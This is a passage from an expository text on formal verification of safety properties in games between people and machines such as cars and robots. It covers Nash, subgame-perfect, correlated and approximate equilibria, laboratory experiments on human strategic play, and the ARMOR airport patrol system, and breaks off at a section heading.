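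Many of these punishments are also implausible because they would hurt whoever carried them out, like the pedestrian's threat to step out whatever the car does. In Brice's example, two people can sign a document one after the other, and both earn money only if both sign. It is a Nash equilibrium for neither to sign, even though the second would lose money by refusing once the first had signed. The aisle equilibrium in which the worker stays back has the same flaw, because if she did step in, the robot would miss its own goal by keeping going.

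Such threats add equilibria to NE(G), which affects the two questions in opposite ways. E-Nash becomes easier to pass because there are more candidates and one is enough. A designer who asks whether a warehouse has a stable arrangement that keeps workers out of the aisle will get the answer yes, even though the arrangement depends on a threat that a goal-directed robot would not carry out. A-Nash becomes harder to pass because the property must also hold in the implausible equilibria. This makes a safety guarantee more conservative, since the proof covers some behaviour that nobody expects. But the extra equilibria don't include a worker stepping into the aisle by mistake, which is the most likely cause of an accident.

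Subgame-perfect equilibrium removes threats that a player would regret carrying out. In Brice's example, the only outcome left is that both people sign, and in the aisle example, that the robot brakes. The property F worker_through, which failed A-Nash, now holds in every remaining equilibrium. As always with a smaller allowed set, the result does not cover the excluded behaviour, in this case a robot that keeps going.

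Subgame perfection does not rule out a threat if carrying it out leaves the player no worse off. Suppose the aisle is wide enough for the robot to get through even after hitting the worker. The robot then reaches its goal whether or not it brakes, so not braking is consistent with subgame perfection, and so is the equilibrium in which the worker stays back. With yes-or-no goals, even the collision becomes a subgame-perfect outcome, because the worker does no better by staying back. Any player whose goal is already settled can make the same kind of threat. A colleague who has finished her own work could hold a door shut against the worker forever without affecting her own goal, and in the model this is as rational as opening it.

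## A street crossing with several equilibria: must all of them be safe?

People can get hurt even in a game that passes A-Nash, the strictest of EVE's checks. At the unmarked crossing, crossing alone is worth 1, waiting 0 and a collision −9. In both deterministic equilibria, one side crosses and the other waits. EVE considers only deterministic strategies, so "no collision" passes both E-Nash and A-Nash.

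Now let the players randomise. If the pedestrian goes with probability q, the car's average payoff from going is

−9q + (1 − q) = 1 − 10q,

and its payoff from waiting is 0. The car has no reason to prefer one action only if the two are equal, which requires q = 0.1. By symmetry, the car must also go with probability 0.1. This is the third equilibrium, and the probability of a collision in it is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Both wait 81% of the time. Each side earns 0 on average, which the car could also get by always waiting, without any collisions. Few people toss a mental coin before crossing, but the same figures describe a town where one driver in ten and one pedestrian in ten always go.

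The two sides are also certain to collide if each expects the other to give way, because they are then playing their parts in different equilibria. If each side independently expects either equilibrium with equal probability, they collide in a quarter of encounters.

The pedestrian may also be slightly careless. Suppose the car always goes. A pedestrian who steps out with probability q loses 9q on average compared with waiting. If her average loss is at most ε, q can be as high as ε/9, which is also the probability of a collision. An average loss of 0.09, less than a tenth of the value of getting across, allows a collision in 1% of encounters.

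EVE would miss the randomised equilibrium only because it leaves out random choices, and a tool that included them would reject the property. The clash of expectations is a deeper problem because A-Nash covers only equilibrium profiles, each of which gives one strategy for every player. It covers "car goes, pedestrian waits" and "car waits, pedestrian goes", but not "both go", even though each player's strategy in "both go" appears in a profile that it does cover. A designer could instead collect every pedestrian strategy that appears in some equilibrium and prove the requirement against all of them. At the crossing, that set contains both going and waiting, so the proof would have to cover the worst case.

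### When the parts are interchangeable

In two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, combining parts of different equilibria does no harm. Let u(a, b) be what the first player wins from the second when they play a and b, and suppose that (a, b) and (a′, b′) are both equilibria. Then

u(a, b) ≥ u(a′, b) ≥ u(a′, b′).

The first inequality holds because a is a best response to b. The second holds because b′ is a best response to a′, so playing b instead can't cost the second player less. Exchanging the two equilibria gives

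u(a′, b′) ≥ u(a, b′) ≥ u(a, b),

so all four amounts equal the same number v. Now take the combination (a′, b). Against b, the first player can't win more than v, since a already wins as much as possible. Against a′, the second player can't lose less than v, since b′ already keeps the loss as low as possible. So (a′, b) is an equilibrium too, and so is (a, b′).

Game theorists call this property interchangeability. A-Nash therefore covers every combination of parts, because each combination is an equilibrium. An equilibrium strategy in such a game also secures v against anything the opponent does, so it is a worst-case strategy. *Correlated Equilibria and Fairness in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a security protocol in which an attacker tries to maximise the probability of a successful attack and a defender tries to minimise it.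 If the attacker plays badly, the defender only becomes safer.

The crossing isn't a zero-sum game, because both sides lose in a collision, and each side's best action depends on what the other does. Most accidents between people and machines are like this, because nobody wants them.

### Recommending an equilibrium

E-Nash requires only one safe equilibrium, which is enough for a designer who can tell everyone which equilibrium to play. A warehouse manager can train all the workers, and a town can put up priority signs. If everyone knows the recommendation and expects the others to follow it, nobody gains by departing from it. The maker of a car sold in forty countries can't instruct the pedestrians, so knowing that one equilibrium is safe doesn't help much in predicting what will happen. A-Nash is the better test for that maker, though it still assumes that everyone ends up in the same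 equilibrium.

A recommendation can be both stable and dangerous. Suppose the rule is that cars go and pedestrians wait, but 5% of pedestrians don't know it. A driver's average payoff from going is 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, so following the rule is still better than waiting, even though 5% of encounters end in a collision. Drivers have a reason to abandon the rule only when more than 10% of pedestrians ignore it.

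If the rule is instead that pedestrians go and cars wait, a pedestrian who doesn't know it loses time at worst. A manufacturer who controls the car and can choose the rule should choose this one, because a car that waits is safe whatever pedestrians do.

### How PRISM-games chooses

PRISM-games, the model checker for stochastic games, selects equilibria by their total payoff. In their review of probabilistic model checking, Kwiatkowska and colleagues give an example with two robots that cross a row of three cells in opposite directions. If both try to enter the same cell, they crash with probability 0.1 and otherwise stay where they are. One of the formulas is

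⟨⟨robot₁ : robot₂⟩⟩max≥2 (P[F goal₁] + P[¬crash U^≤10 goal₂]).

The property is true if some subgame-perfect equilibrium has the highest sum of the two probabilities among all such equilibria, and that sum is at least 2. Both probabilities must then be 1. This is an E-Nash question restricted to the equilibria with the highest sum, which are called welfare-optimal. An equilibrium with a lower sum doesn't affect the answer, even if the robots crash in it.

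At the crossing, both deterministic equilibria have a total of 1, so welfare doesn't decide between them. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note in their work on correlated equilibria that the underlying solvers accept lower-priority objectives, which can break such ties consistently. Two robots running the same software can use the same tie-break, but a driver and a pedestrian can't unless they share a rule.

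A correlated equilibrium adds a signal that gives each player an instruction, chosen so that nobody gains by disobeying if the others obey. A traffic light at the crossing could let each side go half the time, for an average payoff of 0.5 each. Ignoring a red light would lower a player's payoff by 9, and ignoring a green light would lower it by 1. Correlated equilibria are also much easier to compute, because the conditions on the probabilities are linear. For one kind of random game with three players and four actions each, finding the welfare-optimal correlated equilibrium took 0.08 seconds, while finding the welfare-optimal Nash equilibrium took about 600. With eight players and two actions each, the correlated computation took 0.3 seconds, while the Nash one exceeded its 30-minute limit.

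Kwiatkowska and colleagues also let the tool select the fairest equilibrium, the one with the smallest difference between the players' payoffs. This equilibrium may not be safe. At the crossing, the fairest Nash equilibrium is the randomised one, in which both sides get 0, and it is the only one with collisions.

The same thing happens in their own example, in which three cars meet at an intersection and car 2's path crosses those of cars 1 and 3. A car receives 5 for getting through and −5 for yielding, but if all three yield, each receives −10. In an accident, a car receives −100 if it had the right of way and −1,000 if it should have yielded. The last column follows from the probabilities they report.

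| Selected equilibrium | What the cars do | Average payoffs | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total, Nash or correlated | car 2 yields, the others proceed | 5, −5, 5 | none |
| Fairest Nash | car 1 yields, car 2 yields 86% of the time, car 3 yields 98.5% of the time | −9.3, −9.9, −9.3 | 0.2% |
| Fairest correlated | a signal lets either car 2 or the other two through, with equal probability | 0, 0, 0 | none |

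Even the welfare-optimal choice assumes that all the drivers will follow the same equilibrium. Car 2 gets −5 in the selected equilibrium, but in another it proceeds, the others yield, and it gets 5. If its driver acts on the second equilibrium and the others on the first, all three crash. Kwiatkowska and colleagues warn that when an equilibrium favours some players, the rest may be tempted to deviate.

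The drivers also have to know each other's payoffs. In one variant, car 2 has a reckless driver, who loses only 4.5 in a crash of all three cars but 5 by yielding. The welfare-optimal Nash equilibrium then changes to one in which cars 1 and 3 have to yield. If they don't know that car 2's driver is reckless, they still proceed, and car 2 proceeds too.

For the correlated equilibrium, the study reports that car 2 still yields, as before. This can only be approximately right, because if the signal always told car 2 to yield, its driver would gain 0.5 by disobeying. The signal works if, about once in 2,000 times, it tells car 1 to yield too, since car 2 would then risk a crash with car 3 alone and still lose 1,000 if it crashed. Some even rarer exceptions are needed to keep car 1 obedient. To be deterred, a reckless driver would have to know about these exceptions and calculate the risk.

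### Predicting the equilibrium, or leaving only one

Without a signal, a designer might try to predict which equilibrium people will reach. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two criteria, payoff dominance and risk dominance. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every player gets more in it. To apply risk dominance in a game with two players and two actions each, the designer takes what each player would lose by deviating alone from an equilibrium and multiplies the two losses. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant.

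The two criteria can conflict. Suppose two workers can lift a beam together and get 4 each. A worker who doesn't lift gets 3, and one who lifts without the other gets 0. Lifting together is payoff-dominant. The product of the workers' losses from switching unilaterally is 1 × 1 = 1 when both lift and 3 × 3 = 9 when neither does, so not lifting is risk-dominant. A worker should lift only if the other is at least 75% likely to lift too.

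At the crossing, neither criterion favors either of the two deterministic equilibria. Each equilibrium is better for one side and worse for the other, and both products are 1 × 9 = 9. If the pedestrian would lose 99 instead of 9 in a collision, the product is 99 when the pedestrian waits and still 9 when the car waits, so risk dominance selects the equilibrium in which the car goes. This is plausible as a prediction, since people with more to lose tend to be more careful, but a car designed to follow this rule would be more likely to go the more severely it could hurt someone.

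It is safer to change the game so that only one equilibrium remains, because the driver then no longer has to guess what the pedestrian expects. Suppose a driver who goes while a pedestrian is at the crossing must pay a fine worth 2. Going now gives the driver −1 if the pedestrian waits and −11 if the pedestrian also goes, so waiting is better either way. The pedestrian's best response is to go, and this is the only equilibrium, even if the players can randomise.

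A penalty that applies only after a collision works less well. If it raises the driver's loss from 9 to 99, all three equilibria remain. In the randomised one, the driver still goes with probability 0.1, but the pedestrian now goes with probability 0.01 instead of 0.1, since this keeps the driver indifferent under the larger loss. Collisions become ten times rarer in that equilibrium, but a driver and a pedestrian who expect different equilibria can still collide.

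Either penalty works only if drivers notice the pedestrian and care about the money. The maker of an automated car can program it to wait, so no fine is needed.

### From equilibrium to the worst case

An ε-equilibrium is a profile from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone. With ε = 0 it is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, and raising ε can only add profiles. The next table shows how likely a collision can become at the crossing. In the middle column, the car always goes and the pedestrian steps out with probability ε/9. In the last column, both go with the same probability p. Each loses p(10p − 1) compared with waiting, so p can rise until this loss equals ε.

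| ε | Collisions if the car always goes | Collisions if both randomise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1% |
| 0.09 | 1% | 2.5% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 12.5% |
| 4.5 | 50% | 52% |
| 9 | 100% | 100% |

Nobody at the crossing can gain more than 9 by changing their own action, so every profile is an ε-equilibrium when ε = 9. Checking all the ε-equilibria is then the same as planning for the worst case.

A designer can measure how much a guarantee depends on rationality by finding the largest ε at which it still holds. If at most 1% of encounters may end in a collision, a car that always goes meets this requirement for ε up to 0.09. A pedestrian who follows the softmax model with sensitivity 0.5 loses slightly more than 0.09. A car that always waits meets the requirement for every ε.

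However, the value of ε means little without the payoffs. If the modeller sets the pedestrian's penalty for being hit at 999 instead of 9, an ε of 0.09 allows a collision in only about one encounter in 11,000, even though the pedestrian is no more careful than before.

### Games without an equilibrium

Approximate equilibria also help with games that have no exact equilibrium. If a game has no equilibrium, every claim about all its equilibria is true, including that they are all safe and that they are all unsafe. Mean-payoff games, where each player wants the highest long-run average payoff, always have a Nash equilibrium but may have no subgame-perfect one.

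In an example from Brice, Alice and Bob take turns to continue or stop, and Alice begins. While they continue, Alice gets 0 points per step and Bob gets 3. If Alice stops, both get 1 point per step from then on, and if Bob stops, both get 2. Only the long run counts, so if someone stops, the earlier steps don't affect the payoffs. The system is a third player that has no moves and always gets 0.

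Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2022), in *Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Mean-payoff Games*, developed a method called negotiation that can show why this game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium. It first sets each player's demand at the average payoff they can secure on their turn if everyone else is hostile. The runs that meet these demands are exactly those that Nash equilibria can produce. But hostile opponents might also harm themselves, so the method then raises each player's demand to what that player can secure when the others accept only runs that meet their own demands, and repeats this step.

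| Round | Alice demands | Bob demands | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | Each can stop. |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | If Alice continues, Bob has to stop: continuing forever gives her too little, and her stopping later gives him too little. |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | Alice no longer stops, so Bob can continue forever. |
| 3 | – | – | No run gives Alice 2 and Bob 3. |

When the demands settle, the runs that meet them are exactly those of the subgame-perfect equilibria. Here no run meets them. (In other games, the rounds may never finish, so Brice and colleagues compute the final demands with a geometric method instead.)

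Now suppose the system must get an average of more than 1. The system always gets 0, yet the requirement passes the check over all subgame-perfect equilibria. Brice calls this the "temptation of chaos". The danger is greatest when a program searches for controllers that pass the check, because it might find one that passes only because it leaves people without a rational response.

His repair, achaotic rational verification, uses the smallest ε for which an approximate subgame-perfect equilibrium exists, meaning that no player can gain more than ε by deviating after any history. In the example, that ε is 1. Every objection in the negotiation came from a player who could gain exactly 1, so the objections hold for any smaller ε but not for ε = 1. For instance, Alice and Bob can both plan to stop whenever it is their turn. Alice could gain 1 by continuing, because Bob would then stop, while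 Bob could gain nothing by deviating. The system still gets 0, so the repaired check correctly rejects the requirement.

Brice and colleagues prove that every mean-payoff game has such a smallest ε. A computer can find it by binary search, testing at each step whether an approximate equilibrium exists. Each test is a hard problem, so the repaired check is probably harder than the original, which was coNP-complete.

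The repair also moves the check towards the worst case. With ε = 1, it is acceptable for Alice to stop, for Bob to stop, or for both to continue forever, so the check no longer excludes anything these two could do. The same ε applies to every player, including those who have nothing to do with the conflict. Suppose the model also contains a crossing where the car always goes and a pedestrian arrives repeatedly. Her best response is to wait every time. But because Alice and Bob can't settle, the check now allows her to lose an average of 1 per encounter, so she can step in front of the car one time in nine.

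## The centipede game and other experiments: how people depart from equilibrium

Checking only equilibria leaves out much of what people could do, and laboratory experiments can measure how often people depart from equilibrium. In a typical experiment, students play a short game for real money under rules and payoffs that the experimenter sets. Researchers can therefore treat the game as a small system to verify, prove what happens in every equilibrium, and compare that with what the students did.

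### Take or pass

*An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1992) studied a game in which two players take turns deciding what to do with two piles of money, which start at 40 cents and 10 cents. On each turn, a player can take the larger pile, which ends the game and leaves the smaller pile to the other player, or pass, which doubles both piles. The short version has at most four moves.

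| How the game ends | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| First player takes at move 1 | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| Second player takes at move 2 | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| First player takes at move 3 | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| Second player takes at move 4 | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| Nobody takes | $6.40 | $1.60 |

Backward induction finds the subgame-perfect equilibrium by starting from the last move. At move 4, the second player gets $3.20 by taking and $1.60 by passing, so she takes. At move 3, the first player can expect only $0.80 after passing, so he takes $1.60. By the same reasoning, the second player takes at move 2 and the first player at move 1. The game's other Nash equilibria also end at move 1, so the property "the first player takes at once" passes A-Nash.

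People rarely behaved this way. According to EconPort, an online resource on economics experiments, the first player took at once in 7% of the four-move games and 1% of the six-move games. When the researchers quadrupled all payoffs in the four-move game, the figure was 15%. Both players passed to the end in about 5% of the four-move games, 1% of the six-move games and 5% of the high-payoff games.

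McKelvey and Palfrey suggest that players allow for a small chance of facing an altruist, who always passes. A selfish player then has a reason to pass early too. With these payoffs, passing once and then taking earns the first player more on average than taking at once if the second player passes with probability above 1/7. In the four-move games, about 62% of the second players who reached move 2 passed, so passing once and then taking was worth about $1.06 on average, compared with 40 cents for taking at once, the equilibrium action.

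Suppose the experimenters want to know how much a game will cost them. The middle column is calculated from how often the games ended at each move.

| Version | Payout in equilibrium | Average payout | Largest possible payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four moves | $0.50 | $2.14 | $8 |
| Six moves | $0.50 | $5.72 | $32 |
| Four moves, high payoffs | $2.00 | $7.70 | $32 |

An experimenter who budgets 50 cents for each four-move game will have too little to pay the players in 93% of games. The total payout cannot exceed $8, whatever the players do, and it reached $8 in about one game in 20.

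A property that holds in equilibrium can still hold when players depart from equilibrium. In equilibrium, the first player gets at least 40 cents. Although 93% of the four-move games departed from equilibrium, the first player got less than 40 cents only in the 36% of games in which the second player took at move 2. The first player can also guarantee 40 cents by taking at once, and this guarantee doesn't depend on the second player's rationality.

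### Guesses and efforts

In 1995 Rosemarie Nagel published an experiment in which students in groups of 15 to 18 each picked a number from 0 to 100. In one version, the prize went to whoever came closest to two thirds of the group's average. The average can't exceed 100, so the target can't exceed 67, and it makes no sense to guess above 67. If everyone realises this, the target can't exceed 44, and repeating the argument leads everyone to guess 0, which is the only equilibrium.

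In the first round, the average guess was about 37 and nobody guessed 0. The target was therefore around 24, so a guess of 40 was closer to it than a guess of 0. Guesses fell over the next three rounds.

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil ran a coordination experiment in 1990 with groups of 14 to 16 people. Each person chose an effort from 1 to 7 and received, in cents,

60 + 20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 10 × (own effort).

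If everyone chooses 7, each gets $1.30, and if everyone chooses 1, each gets 70 cents. Someone who chooses 7 when the lowest effort is 1 gets only 10 cents. Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, because raising your own effort by one step costs 10 cents without raising the lowest effort, while lowering it by one step saves 10 cents but loses 20.

A check over the equilibria in which nobody randomises can therefore prove that everyone chooses the same effort, but it cannot prove which effort they choose. Players did not all choose the same effort in the first round, when 31% chose 7, 2% chose 1 and the rest chose something in between. By the tenth round, 72% chose 1, the effort level in the equilibrium that is worst for everybody. When the same two people played together repeatedly, most pairs settled on 7.

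The result depends on the least cooperative member of the group, as it did for the robot that needed everyone in a crowd to make room. Many safety properties are similar, because one person's action is enough to break them.

### Changing the payoffs but not the equilibrium

In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) tested two versions of each game. In one, people behaved much as equilibrium theory predicts. Changing the payoffs then either changed behaviour but not the equilibrium, or changed the equilibrium but had little effect on behaviour. The players were economics students at the University of Virginia who had already played other games in the same session.

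One pair of experiments used the traveler's dilemma, and the same 50 people played both versions. Two players each claim an amount between 180 and 300 cents, and both receive the lower claim. If the claims differ, the player who claimed more also pays R cents to the other. For any R above 1, a player does best by claiming one cent less than the other, down to the minimum of 180, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim 180. When R was 180, nearly 80% of the players claimed exactly 180, and the average claim was 201. When R was 5, about as many claimed the maximum of 300, and the average was 280.

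Approximate equilibria help explain the difference. If both players claim 300 and R is 5, a player who switches to 299 gets 304 cents, a gain of 4. Two claims of 300 are therefore an ε-equilibrium for ε = 4 cents. If R is 180, the same switch gains 179 cents. A check that allowed for errors of 4 cents would have covered what most people did in the low-bonus game, although their claims were as far from the equilibrium as the rules permit.

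A second game, by David Kreps, is more troubling for a verifier. The second player has four options, and about two thirds of the people in that role chose the one that appears in no Nash equilibrium. The table shows the second player's payoffs in cents.

| | Left | Middle | Non-Nash | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First player chooses Top** | 50 | 45 | 30 | −250 |
| **First player chooses Bottom** | −250 | −100 | 30 | 40 |

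The non-equilibrium option pays 30 cents whatever the first player does, while every other option risks losing at least a dollar for a possible gain of 10 to 20 cents. The people who chose it were planning for the worst case. When Goeree and Holt added 300 cents to every payoff, so that nobody could lose money, 64% still chose it. An equilibrium check on this game would leave out the action people chose most often.

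Goeree and Holt also tested threats that subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out. A first player could choose a safe option or a risky one that reduced the second player's payoff. If the first player took the risk, the second could pay to punish them. When punishing cost 40 cents, 88% of the first players took the risk, and nobody punished them. When it cost 2 cents, the first player stayed safe in about a third of the 25 pairs, took the risk and was punished in another third, and took the risk without being punished in the rest. So about half of the second players who could punish for 2 cents did so, behavior that a verifier relying on subgame perfection would have excluded.

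### What experience changes

Goeree and Holt report that many game theorists expect behaviour to converge to equilibrium under the right conditions. The centipede game provides some support for this, as players tend to take earlier as they gain experience. *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015) repeated the game over ten rounds with changing opponents, and play moved towards the equilibrium somewhat faster than in the original experiment.

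Experience doesn't always have this effect. In a repeated traveler's dilemma with claims between 80 and 200 cents, the equilibrium claim is 80 cents whatever the bonus. With a bonus of 80 cents, claims averaged 81 in the last three rounds. With a bonus of 5 cents, the average rose from about 180 in the first round to 196 in the fifth, then stayed near 190. In the effort game, the groups converged, but to the worst equilibrium.

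Where people do learn, they learn by losing a few cents in earlier rounds. A safety requirement has to hold in those rounds too.

Experts come closest to equilibrium in zero-sum games. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta examined 1,417 penalty kicks in professional football and found that kickers scored about equally often whichever side they chose. Equilibrium requires this because a kicker who scored more often on one side should use that side more. But zero-sum games are also where an equilibrium guarantee doesn't depend on the opponent's skill.

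The evidence on how experts play the centipede game is disputed. Palacios-Huerta and Volij reported in 2009 that when chess players played it at tournaments, the first player stopped at once in 69% of games. In a laboratory version, chess players were more likely to follow the equilibrium against one another than against students. In *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) also tested chess players, but only about 4% of games ended at the first move.

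Levitt and colleagues also tested backward induction with Race to 100, a game without the temptation of a growing pile. In one version, players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins. A player who brings the total to 90 can guarantee a win, because the opponent must leave it between 91 and 99. The same holds for 80, 70 and so on down to 10. Many of the chess players played this game perfectly, so an inability to reason backwards probably doesn't explain why they passed in the centipede game. They probably expected the other player to pass too, or didn't mind if the other player gained.

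### Three models of imperfect players

Quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995, combines the softmax model with equilibrium. Each player judges each action by how well it does against the other players' actual, noisy behaviour. One player's mistakes therefore change another's incentives, and that player's response changes the first player's incentives.

A matching game from Goeree and Holt is an example. The row player chooses Top or Bottom, and the column player chooses Left or Right. Payoffs are in cents, with the row player's listed first.

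| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 320, 40 | 40, 80 |
| **Bottom** | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

In the Nash equilibrium, the row player must choose Top exactly half the time to make the column player indifferent. Changing the row player's payoff of 320 to 80 or 44 doesn't affect this probability, because it depends only on the column player's payoffs. In the experiment, however, 96% of row players chose Top when the payoff was 320, 48% when it was 80, and 8% when it was 44.

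In a quantal response equilibrium with a sensitivity of 0.03 for each cent of payoff, the row player chooses Top about 85% of the time and the column player chooses Left about 30% of the time. These probabilities are an equilibrium because each is the softmax response to the other. If the column player chooses Left 30% of the time, Top is worth about 125 cents on average and Bottom about 68, so the softmax formula gives Top a probability of about 85%. If the row player chooses Top 85% of the time, Right is worth about 74 cents and Left about 46, which gives Left a probability of about 30%. The model correctly predicts a strong preference for Top, but no value of the sensitivity raises the predicted share of Top choices much above 85%, well short of the observed 96%.

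Level-k models drop the requirement that beliefs match behaviour. A level-0 player chooses at random or by a simple rule. A level-1 player gives the best response to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. In Nagel's game, random guesses average 50, so level 1 guesses about 33, level 2 about 22 and level 3 about 15. In the matching game, a level-1 row player expects 180 cents from Top and 60 from Bottom, so chooses Top. A level-2 column player anticipates this and chooses Right, as 84% of the column players did.

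The cognitive hierarchy model, which Camerer, Ho and Chong proposed in 2004, has each player respond to a mixture of all the lower levels. The share of players at level k is

f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!,

where τ is the average level. Camerer and colleagues found that a value of about 1.5 fits many games. This makes 22% of players level 0 and 33% level 1. A level-2 player therefore believes that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1, expects an average guess of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and guesses about 27. Working through the higher levels in the same way gives an average guess of about 33.5 for the whole group. The observed average was about 37, so the model is much closer than the equilibrium prediction of 0.

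### Predicting play in 2,416 games

These models came from a few dozen well-known games, so it was unclear how well they would work in other games. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, tested them on 2,416 computer-generated two-player games with two actions per player. Online, 4,673 people in the United States made 93,460 choices. Each played up to 20 different games, with a new opponent every time and no feedback until the end. They received $2 plus a bonus of up to 50 cents based on one randomly chosen game.

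The researchers also trained a neural network to predict directly from the payoffs what share of people would choose each action. The network had no built-in theory of strategic behaviour, and the researchers used its accuracy to estimate how predictable people are. A model's completeness is its improvement over random guessing as a percentage of the network's improvement. The typical errors below are the square roots of the mean squared errors in the preprint by Zhu and colleagues (2024).

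| Model | Typical error, percentage points | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Both actions equally likely | 30 | 0% |
| Nash equilibrium | 40 | 22% |
| Level 1 with noise and risk aversion | 15 | 82% |
| Level 2 with noise, beliefs about others' noise, and risk aversion | 13 | 86% |
| The same, with noise and beliefs varying by game | 10 | 96% |
| The same, with a mixture of levels that also varies by game | 10 | 97% |
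| Neural network | 9 | 100% |

By this measure of error, Nash equilibrium did worse than assuming people choose by coin toss. It usually predicts that people will choose one action with certainty, so its error is large when they don't. Its 22% completeness applies only to a second measure, which tests whether predictions rise and fall with the observed shares. The sample excluded games whose only equilibrium is randomised, so the result doesn't cover games like matching pennies.

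The best model kept its accuracy on 500 new games played by 1,008 new participants, with a typical error of 9 points. This is strong evidence that simple ideas about noise and limited reasoning describe how people behave when they first play a game.

It also shows that the sensitivity in the softmax model varies with the game. Allowing for this variation accounts for much of the improvement from 86% to 96%. People chose more reliably when one equilibrium gave both players their highest payoff, and less reliably when the players' possible payoffs were very unequal or the best response took more steps to find. A modeller therefore can't assume that a sensitivity estimated in one game applies to a street crossing.

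*ElementaryNet* (d'Eon, Murad and colleagues, 2026) presents a neural network that provably cannot reason about what other players will do. By itself, the network predicted people's choices far worse than an earlier network without that restriction. When the researchers added simulated players who respond to its predictions, as in a level-k model, the two networks predicted equally well. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) fits programs to individual people's play in repeated games and scores them on data not used in the fitting.

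Models of individuals could matter for safety, because an average doesn't show how people differ. If pedestrians at a crossing step out 5% of the time, each of them might do so one time in 20, or one person in 20 might always do so. A car that meets the same commuters every morning faces different risks in the two cases.

### Common behaviour and rare behaviour

A model that predicts average play well puts no useful limit on how often people choose rare actions. In Zhu and colleagues' data, about 39 people made a choice in each game. If an action has a true probability of 1%, there is a 68% chance that none of 39 people will choose it. Even if nobody does, the data would show only, with 95% confidence, that its probability is below about 7%. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 would require about 30,000 people to play the same game without anyone choosing the action.

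A fitted model assigns a probability to actions that nobody chose, but that number comes from the shape of the model's curve. Suppose people choose the worse of two actions 1% of the time when it lowers their payoff by a certain amount. The softmax model predicts that if the loss doubles, they will do so only about 0.01% of the time. This is reasonable if all errors come from misjudging payoffs. But suppose one person in 1,000 acts without looking, whatever the stakes. The true rate is then about 0.11%, or 11 times the prediction. Adding those people to the model would change its predicted shares by only a tenth of a percentage point. Typical prediction errors are around 10 points, so a comparison of models would not reveal such people.

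Such behaviour is also difficult to detect during operation. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes tests for whether repeated play departs from an equilibrium. The tests are designed for departures of at least some fixed size, because they might never reliably detect arbitrarily small ones. A pedestrian at the unmarked crossing might step in front of a moving car once in 10,000 encounters. Somebody would be hit each time, but the pedestrian's average loss would be so small that such a test could miss the behaviour.

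Laboratory experiments may also understate how closely people follow equilibrium in practice. Most participants play an unfamiliar game for small sums, while drivers and pedestrians have years of practice and much more to lose. Higher stakes appeared to bring play closer to equilibrium in the centipede game, where quadrupling the payoffs raised the share of immediate takes from 7% to 15%. But in another of Goeree and Holt's games, the first player could choose a safe option or trust the second player not to lower both players' payoffs. When Goeree and Holt multiplied nearly all payoffs by five, only 16% of pairs reached the subgame-perfect outcome, compared with about a third at the original payoffs.

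In other ways the laboratory makes rational behaviour easier. Participants sit still, see every payoff in a table and have time to think, whereas a pedestrian has no such table and may not have seen the car. Zhu and colleagues also admitted only people with a record of acceptable work on the recruitment site, and made them pass a quiz about the payoff table before playing.

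## Airport patrols: committing to a strategy against human attackers

Someone planning to attack an airport can watch the police for weeks, while a pedestrian has only a second or two to decide, so it is more plausible to assume that the attacker acts rationally. A security program called ARMOR relied on that assumption. The police at Los Angeles International Airport began using it in August 2007 to decide where to put vehicle checkpoints, and from November they also used it to assign dog teams to terminals.

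*Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) explains that the airport police had too few officers to watch every road and terminal. They used to open each checkpoint on alternate days, a pattern an observer could learn. ARMOR instead picks locations at random, with higher probabilities for places where an attack would do more harm. If it gives one pair of roads a probability of 70% and two other pairs 15% each, an observer can learn these probabilities but not which pair the police will choose tomorrow.

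### Committing first

ARMOR treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds after observing it. Committing first can be an advantage. Pita and colleagues give an example, with the leader's payoff listed first:

| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays a** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Leader plays b** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

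If both players choose at the same time, the leader plays a, which is better for her whatever the follower does. The follower then plays c, and the leader gets 2. If she commits to b, the follower prefers d, and she gets 3. If she commits to choosing between a and b with a fair coin toss, the follower expects 0.5 from c and 1 from d, so the follower still plays d, and the leader gets 3.5 on average.

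At the airport, the police lead and the attacker follows. The game isn't zero-sum, since even an attacker who gets caught may gain publicity. ARMOR allows for several types of attacker, such as smugglers and terrorists, each with its own payoffs and probability of appearing. The largest game for the dog teams had 784 possible police assignments and four types of attacker, each with eight options (attack one of seven terminals or none). ARMOR solved it within 80 seconds.

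The solution is a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. For each set of patrol probabilities, the attacker picks the target that is best for him, and if several are equally good, he picks the one the defender prefers. The defender chooses the probabilities that give her the highest average payoff under this rule. In the weak version, the attacker breaks ties by picking the target that is worst for her.

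In the model, three dog teams that chose terminals using ARMOR's probabilities did better than six that chose terminals with equal probability. On Fridays, the police scored 1.37 with the three teams and −1.47 with the six. These scores assume that attackers behave as the model predicts. Police also made several arrests at ARMOR's checkpoints, typically of people bringing weapons to the airport, but Pita et al. point out that this wasn't a controlled experiment.

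### One patrol and two targets

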